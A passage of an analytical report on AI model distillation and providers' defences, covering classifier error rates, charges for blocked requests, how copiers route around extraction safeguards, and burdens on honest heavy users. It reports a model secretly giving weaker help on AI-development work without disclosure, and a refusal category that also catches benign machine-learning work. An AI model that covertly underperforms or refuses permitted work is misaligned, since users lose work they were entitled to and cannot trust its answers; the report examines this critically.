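An honest customer incurs the penalty f only when the classifier wrongly blocks a request. If it blocks a share α of honest requests, the average penalty is α·f per honest request.

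Alibaba's higher break-even estimate of $2.98 is $2.77 more than the 21-cent exchange on Opus 5.5. The false-positive rate is 0.1 percent, the most Anthropic allows for a safeguard whose blocks it bills.

| Extraction attempts blocked | Penalty needed per block | Average cost to honest customers per request |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | $0.03 | 0.003 cents |
| 90% | $0.31 | 0.03 cents |
| 50% | $2.77 | 0.3 cents |
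| 10% | $24.93 | 2.5 cents |

Raising the price of every exchange to the same break-even point would cost honest customers $2.77 per exchange. With a 90 percent detection rate, the penalty reaches that point at about one nine-thousandth of the cost to them. Providers with an accurate classifier therefore have a strong reason to charge by behavior.

Anthropic charges 0.8 cents for a blocked request of this length, far below the 31 cents needed in the second row. That charge would be high enough only if the classifier stopped more than 99.7 percent of attempts. Anthropic could add a fixed fee to the price of the input, but honest developers would object more strongly to a fee than to the usual rate.

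Mistakes also fall more unevenly than the low average suggests. Suppose copiers send one request in 1,000, and the classifier blocks 90 percent of theirs and 0.1 percent of everyone else's. Out of 100,000 requests, it would block 90 from copiers and about 100 from honest customers, so more than half of the blocked requests would be honest. Developers whose programs routinely ask a model to fill in a "reasoning" field would probably account for a large share of these mistakes.

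The calculation also assumes that the copier pays the bill and that β stays constant. A copier who uses a stolen card passes the penalty to someone else. Once a copier finds a technique that the classifier misses, β is close to zero for that technique until the provider notices, and no reasonable penalty is large enough to deter its use.

### Turning away paying customers

Anthropic acknowledges that incentives across the industry favor doing nothing about distillers, since defenses are expensive and distillers pay for the tokens they use. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up "meaningful revenue" by refusing distillers' paid traffic, which amounted to trillions of tokens.

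The amount depends on the kind of tokens. At Opus 4.7's prices, a trillion tokens would bring in about $1.1 million with the agent mix used earlier, in which most of the input comes from a cache, and $25 million if all of them were output. Five trillion would bring in between $5.6 million and $125 million. A company that spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in a single quarter could afford even the higher figure.

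The provider also loses less than the revenue from those requests, because it avoids the cost of running the model and, when processors are scarce, can sell the capacity to someone else. Some of the payments would have come from stolen cards, and the provider might have had to return that money.

The claim that each trace became 10 to 100 times more expensive also assumes that copiers spent as much as before while collecting 10 to 100 times fewer traces. They can't have paid for the traffic that Anthropic refused, so unless they spent that money on other Claude traffic, the price of a trace rose by less than that.

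A provider has less reason to refuse copiers when other companies share the damage. In a hypothetical market with three similar providers, a copier offers one of them $39 million for exchanges that cost $15.6 million to serve. The resulting copy will take $60 million in sales, $20 million from each provider.

| What happens | Result for the provider that receives the offer | Result for all three together |
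|---|---|---|
| It sells to the copier | gains $3.4 million | lose $36.6 million |
| It refuses and a competitor sells | loses $20 million | lose $36.6 million |
| All three refuse | no change | no change |

All three are better off if nobody sells, but each does better by selling, whatever the others do. Given these incentives, it makes sense that Anthropic has asked the whole industry to adopt defenses and has published its methods, which makes its example easier to follow. A provider with a clear lead bears more of the damage itself, so it has a better reason to act alone.

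Billing blocked requests creates a smaller conflict of interest, since Anthropic now earns money when its classifier wrongly blocks a request. The incentive is slight at less than a cent per block, but it would grow with a penalty of 31 cents or more. A provider that charged such a penalty should let an outside auditor check its false-positive rate.

### Where copiers can go next

OpenAI and Google face the same problem. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has drawn attention to distillation since early 2025 and that Google published a report on it in 2026. The two companies' defenses described earlier are less specific. OpenAI counts failed requests toward rate limits and checks users' identities for some models, and both companies restricted the API features that Carlini and colleagues exploited.

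A copier can split a project among providers based on how well each protects its models. After giving up on copying Fable's cybersecurity skills, Zhipu collected answers from another American company's best model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. Grading doesn't require Claude to reveal its reasoning, so a charge for reasoning extraction wouldn't apply. Anthropic's charge for requests that help develop competing models might apply if the classifier recognized their purpose.

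Copiers can also turn to older models from the same provider. Anthropic's list of models with these classifiers doesn't include Opus 4.8, although the test on SWE-bench Verified shows how much a student model can learn from its traces. Anthropic can still detect and ban accounts that extract data from Opus 4.8. But a provider that protects only its newest models leaves copiers a fairly recent substitute. Their break-even price for copying the new model then can't be much higher than the cost of copying the old one plus the difference in value between the two.

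Resellers could also charge more for accounts created before August 31, because their users can still edit the messages before a thinking block on Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. This advantage ends with Fable 5.2, where Anthropic applies the check to all accounts. The delay gave existing customers a few months to adapt, but it also gave copiers time to use the accounts they already had.

Finally, a copier can ask for output that resembles reasoning but that the provider wants to allow. Anthropic tells developers they may request a short explanation, the evidence behind a result or a summary of the steps Claude took. Honest customers need these to check Claude's work. They are also useful training data, and a classifier strict enough to block them would exceed the 0.1 percent limit on false positives that Anthropic requires it to meet before charging anyone.

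## What the limits cost legitimate heavy users

Honest customers can send as much traffic as copiers do, and it can be just as repetitive, when they run software agents, label data, test models, do academic research or serve many users through one account. A provider that limits such traffic as a sign of copying drives away good customers, and it may not stop much extraction if copiers can spread their requests over thousands of accounts.

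### Why volume is a poor signal

A coding agent can make thousands of requests a day. The table compares daily requests from non-extractive uses, including an assumed 3,000 for a coding agent, with the daily averages of several distillation campaigns.

| Source of the requests | Requests a day | Extraction? |
|---|---|---|
| One coding agent | 3,000 | No |
| Xiaomi, all accounts | 20,000 | Yes |
| 50 developers with one agent each | 150,000 | No |
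| A network of dating apps | 169,000 | No |
| Zhipu, all accounts | 200,000 | Yes |
| DeepSeek in July, all accounts | 864,000 | Yes |
| Alibaba at its peak, all accounts | nearly 3 million | Yes |
| A product that one OpenAI customer was planning | up to 5.2 million | No |

The dating-app figure comes from Anthropic, which found a Chinese studio using Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas. Over two weeks in April 2026, the personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio advertised the service as fully human, so this was fraud, but it wasn't an attempt to copy Claude. The studio's instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary companion app, and an honest app with 25,000 users could easily send as many messages.

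No daily threshold separates the copiers from everyone else. A threshold low enough to catch Xiaomi's whole campaign would also catch the 50 developers, while Alibaba's peak would fall under any threshold high enough for the planned product. Copiers also divide their traffic among accounts, so they look much smaller to the provider than they do in the table. Xiaomi's average account sent about 13 requests a day.

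The form of the traffic helps only a little more in telling legitimate users from copiers. A company that sorts 100,000 customer complaints sends the same instructions 100,000 times, each time with a different complaint, and saves every answer. Birch and colleagues did much the same with reading-comprehension questions to copy one of GPT-3.5 Turbo's skills. The company becomes a copier only if it trains a model on the answers, and it would do that on its own computers, where the provider can't see it.

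Routine testing can take as many requests as extraction. Suppose a firm tests its product on 500 questions, asks each one four times because the answers vary, and runs the test 30 times a month. That makes 60,000 requests a month, slightly more than Muennighoff and colleagues sent to Gemini to build their training set.

According to KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026), an anonymous user of the technology forum Hacker News wrote in November that Anthropic had accused the user's company of distillation and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The user said that the company trains no models and that the automated tests it runs whenever it changes its AI settings might have triggered the accusation. None of this is proven. The user didn't publish Anthropic's message, and Anthropic had not commented publicly two days later. Several readers thought a stolen API key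 was a more likely cause, since a thief's requests appear under the owner's name.

Academic researchers face a particular difficulty because studying how a model reasons can mean asking it to show its reasoning, as distillers do. TechInformed reports that Erik Cambria, a professor of artificial intelligence in Singapore, described the boundary between legitimate use and exploitation as "often blurry".

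### Why most blocked requests can be honest

A classifier that examines the content of requests can do better than a cap, but when extraction is rare, most of the requests it blocks can still be legitimate. Suppose a service receives 10 million legitimate requests and 1,000 extraction attempts a day, or about one attempt per 10,000 requests. A classifier that wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of legitimate requests and catches 90 percent of extraction attempts would block 10,000 legitimate requests and 900 attempts. Only about 8 percent of the blocked requests would be extraction attempts.

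More generally, let π be the share of all requests that are extraction attempts, β the share of those attempts that the classifier blocks, and α the share of honest requests it blocks by mistake. The share of blocks that are correct is then

**π·β / (π·β + (1 − π)·α)**

The table keeps β at 90 percent.

| Extraction attempts | α = 0.1% | α = 0.01% | α = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 requests | 8% | 47% | 90% |
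| 1 in 1,000 | 47% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

A tenfold increase in extraction has almost the same effect on the share of blocks that are correct as a tenfold cut in the classifier's errors. So during a very large extraction campaign, most blocks could be correct even with a mediocre classifier.

A defense that discourages copiers makes its remaining blocks less reliable. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of honest requests. If extraction attempts fall from one request in 1,000 to one in 10,000, the share of its blocks that are correct drops from 47 to 8 percent. The classifier blocks as many honest requests as before but stops far less extraction. A provider should therefore reconsider strict settings once a campaign has ended.

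Error rates per request also understate the effect on agents. If 0.1 percent of requests are wrongly blocked at random, a session of 500 steps has a 39 percent chance of at least one such block, compared with 2 percent for a person who sends 20 prompts.

### Judging accounts over time

A provider can reduce these mistakes by waiting for several flags before it restricts an account. Suppose a million accounts send the 10 million legitimate requests, ten each, and 100 accounts send the 1,000 extraction attempts, also ten each. The provider restricts only accounts with three or more flags in a day.

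Nearly all copying accounts reach three flags. If mistakes are random, an honest account has about a one in 8 million chance of reaching three, and the provider wrongly restricts one account about every eight days.

Real mistakes aren't random, though. Anthropic warns that the wording that triggers its reasoning-extraction classifier can be in a program's standing instructions or a tool description. A program may send that text with every request. If the 10,000 wrongful flags come from 1,000 accounts whose programs trigger the classifier every time, all 1,000 reach the threshold along with the 100 copiers. Only 9 percent of the restricted accounts are then copying, barely more than the 8 percent for single requests.

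Platforms with many users need a different threshold. An account that relays 100,000 honest requests a day would collect about 100 flags by chance, so the provider has to judge it by the share of its requests that are flagged rather than the number. Even then, one user who distills through the platform can push the whole account over the limit unless the platform identifies its customers to the provider. A longer record doesn't protect the owner of a stolen key, because a thief who uses it for weeks produces a consistent history of suspicious requests.

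Averaging over an account also helps copiers who hide their requests among other customers', as some in Anthropic's February report did. If only one of an account's ten daily requests is an extraction attempt, the account will almost never reach three flags in a day.

### Which burdens came from defending against extraction

Customers have complained about many limits that had little to do with copying. The table lists the reasons for several changes that restricted customers or forced them to adapt.

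| Change | Reason | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI begins verifying organizations, April 2025 | Unsafe use | Documents and possible delay |
| Anthropic meters outside agent tools separately, May 2026 | Capacity | Less use for a flat fee |
| Anthropic secretly weakens some answers about AI development, June 2026 | The risk of AI speeding up its own development | Answers that customers can't trust |
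| Anthropic stops new accounts editing the context before a reasoning block, August 2026 | Extraction | Changes to software |
| Anthropic ties reasoning to one account, September 2026 | Extraction and privacy | Lost reasoning when work changes accounts |
| Anthropic bills some blocked requests, September 2026 | Attempts to get around safeguards, including those against extraction | Payment for wrongful blocks |

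The May change provoked the clearest public anger. Axios reported that some replies to a product manager's announcement called the new terms "gaslighting", though Anthropic said the terms should suit the way most people use Claude. Axios attributes the change to a shortage of computing and doesn't mention model copying, so the anger counts as a cost of scarce capacity.

OpenAI presented organization verification as a way to reduce unsafe use by a minority of developers who break its policies. Its terms also forbid using outputs to develop competing models, so the checks may help against extraction, but OpenAI didn't give that as the reason. The checks burden some users more than others. When one ID could verify only one organization every 90 days, a consultant using a single ID to verify separate organizations for five clients would have had to wait 360 days after the first verification to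 complete the last.

### Software that had to change

Anthropic gives extraction as the reason for protecting the context before a reasoning block. The restriction affects programs that edit a conversation while they work, for example by replacing old messages with a summary to save space, inserting reminders, or changing the tools the model can use. Anthropic thinks summarizing is probably the most common reason developers must update their software.

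Developers can avoid errors by having the API discard the affected reasoning, but Anthropic recommends this only as a stopgap because it can significantly increase the number of output tokens. Anthropic also offers a summarizing feature and a way to change tools without editing earlier messages. Leaving the earlier conversation intact benefits honest customers too, because the API can reuse more of its cache, which reduces costs and waiting times.

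Removing private information is more awkward. Anthropic says a developer who deletes a password or a customer's details from a conversation should also delete every reasoning block that came after the information first appeared. Claude then continues without that reasoning.

The cost of updating a program doesn't depend much on how heavily a company uses it. If the work takes an engineer three days at $600 a day, it costs $1,800 whether the company spends $500 a month on Claude or $200,000. New companies also had to adapt first, because on several models the check covers only new accounts. Starting with new accounts was reasonable as a defense, but it meant that an honest startup might have to replace a technique an established competitor was still using.

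Tying reasoning to an account burdens legitimate users less. If an agency builds a program in its own account and then moves the conversations to a client's unlinked account, the API drops the reasoning, and the next response may be slower and use more tokens. Anthropic ties reasoning to accounts partly to protect privacy, since someone with a leaked transcript might otherwise recover private information from the encrypted reasoning.

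### Paying for a wrongful block

Anthropic acknowledges that charging for blocked requests affects some legitimate users, but the direct cost is usually small. The agent step priced earlier would cost about 4.4 cents on Opus 5.5 if the classifier blocked it before any output. A developer who runs 3,000 steps a day and has 0.1 percent of them wrongly blocked would pay about 13 cents a day for those blocks.

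The bill is much larger when a program triggers the classifier at every step. At 4.4 cents each, 3,000 blocked steps would cost $132 and accomplish nothing. According to KIberblick, another Hacker News user reported that Anthropic had flagged an agent for reasoning extraction during harmless work on tax forms. One report isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

Charges for refused requests can also come from safety measures unrelated to extraction. In *Issue*, a complaint on Google's developer forum, a customer wrote that Gemini 3 Pro used no tokens when it blocked an unsafe prompt, but that Gemini 3.1 Pro added a hidden safety instruction, reasoned about the request and wrote a refusal, all of which the customer paid for.

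### The reversal on invisible safeguards

Anthropic placed a controversial restriction on Fable 5 when it released the model in June 2026. The company said the model would give less effective help with some work on developing leading language models, and that users would not be told when this happened. The methods included altering the prompt and adjusting the model's internal activity, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI.

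The stated concern behind the safeguards was recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up the development of its successors, rather than extraction. A company copying Claude might also ask for help building a model, though. Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. If those organizations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguards would have affected at least 30 percent of their requests.

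Anthropic changed the policy within days, after criticism for quietly downgrading requests (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's apology for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now visibly switch to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for each refusal.

Anthropic's explanation also applies to extraction. A visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it to find out what gets past it. The company said it could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it quickly, with very few false positives. Secrecy would also deny copiers the feedback they need to test their techniques. But honest developers could not tell a sabotaged answer from an ordinary mistake, so they would have no reason to appeal. Customers who test models would also get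 misleading results.

The restriction remained after the safeguard became visible. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. Anthropic's June guide defined the category as requests that could help develop competing models, and warned that benign machine-learning work could also trigger it. Since September, customers have also had to pay for requests blocked under this category.

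### What a wrongly limited customer can do

Developers can fix some problems without help if they can see why a request failed. If Anthropic's API gives reasoning extraction as the reason, the developer can look for wording that asks for the model's private notes or a running log of its reasoning, and ask for a short explanation instead. If the reworded request still fails, the developer can send its ID to Anthropic's support team.

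Anthropic also gives some blocked customers a credit that lets them retry the same request on another model and pay the cache price for the input. With a 100,000-token history and a list price of $5 per million input tokens, the credit lowers the input charge from 50 cents to about 5 cents. But Anthropic recommends no substitute model for requests its classifier flags as suspected reasoning extraction, so the credit is of little use to the developers who sent them.

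A provider could automatically refund blocked requests up to a small share of each account's traffic. With an allowance of one in 1,000, the developer with 3,000 daily steps would get up to three refunds a day, enough to cover the expected mistaken blocks. A copier who tested 12,000 extraction techniques would get at most 12. The refund wouldn't restore the lost work, and developers would still have to fix any program that triggers the classifier every time.

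Appeals matter more when the penalty is a ban. In the Hacker News case, if the account is accurate, a company had one day to prove that it wasn't training a model, which is hard to prove even with more time. Logs that connect each batch of requests to a test or product would help, as would separate API keys for testing and live service. Both are on KIberblick's list of precautions, along with a tested alternative provider. To reduce the risk from stolen keys, customers can also use a trial feature, offered by Anthropic since November 5, that accepts requests only from internet addresses they have approved.

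Human review is affordable only if few affected users appeal. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025, or about 7,900 a day, for all kinds of violations. Spending ten minutes reviewing each ban would take about 1,300 hours of work a day. If 5 percent of the account holders appealed and only those bans were reviewed, the work would take about 66 hours a day, or about eight full-time reviewers on duty each day.

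Negotiated quotas solve the problem for large customers who can explain their traffic in advance, but a small firm may have no account manager to ask. Some protections against collective punishment also depend on such contacts. For example, platforms can check through the API whether Anthropic has restricted one of their users, but they must request access to automatic notices through their Anthropic account team.

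Programs for trusted customers may also exclude some legitimate users. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 only to organizations that pass its verification programs, including one for cybersecurity. A provider could use the same approach for model testing by approving a customer's test set and expected volume. But independent researchers might struggle to qualify, and copiers have an incentive to pose as researchers. TechInformed reports that Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts in response to distillation.

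People in countries a provider doesn't serve have none of these remedies. A student in China who buys Claude through a reseller is breaking Anthropic's terms, but may have no interest in copying the model. When Anthropic bans the reseller's accounts, the student loses access along with any distillers and has no legitimate account to appeal from.

### Signs that a limit hurts the wrong users

A provider should record the following before and after it tightens a limit:

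- **Wrongful restrictions.** Reviewers should examine a random sample of restricted accounts as well as the ones that appeal, because many honest customers will simply leave. If most of the sample is honest, the limit is too broad.
- **Sales lost for each exchange prevented.** Suppose a lower cap costs $3 million in legitimate sales and reduces extraction from 10 million exchanges to 9 million. The provider has given up $3 for each exchange it prevented.
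- **Repeated blocks.** A low average can hide a few customers whose software has stopped working, so the provider should count honest accounts that lose more than, say, 5 percent of their requests.
- **Time to restore access.** Separate figures for small firms, researchers and large customers would show whether only those with an account manager get quick help.
- **The resale price of access.** If honest customers are reaching the new limit but resellers haven't raised their prices, copiers have probably found a way around it.
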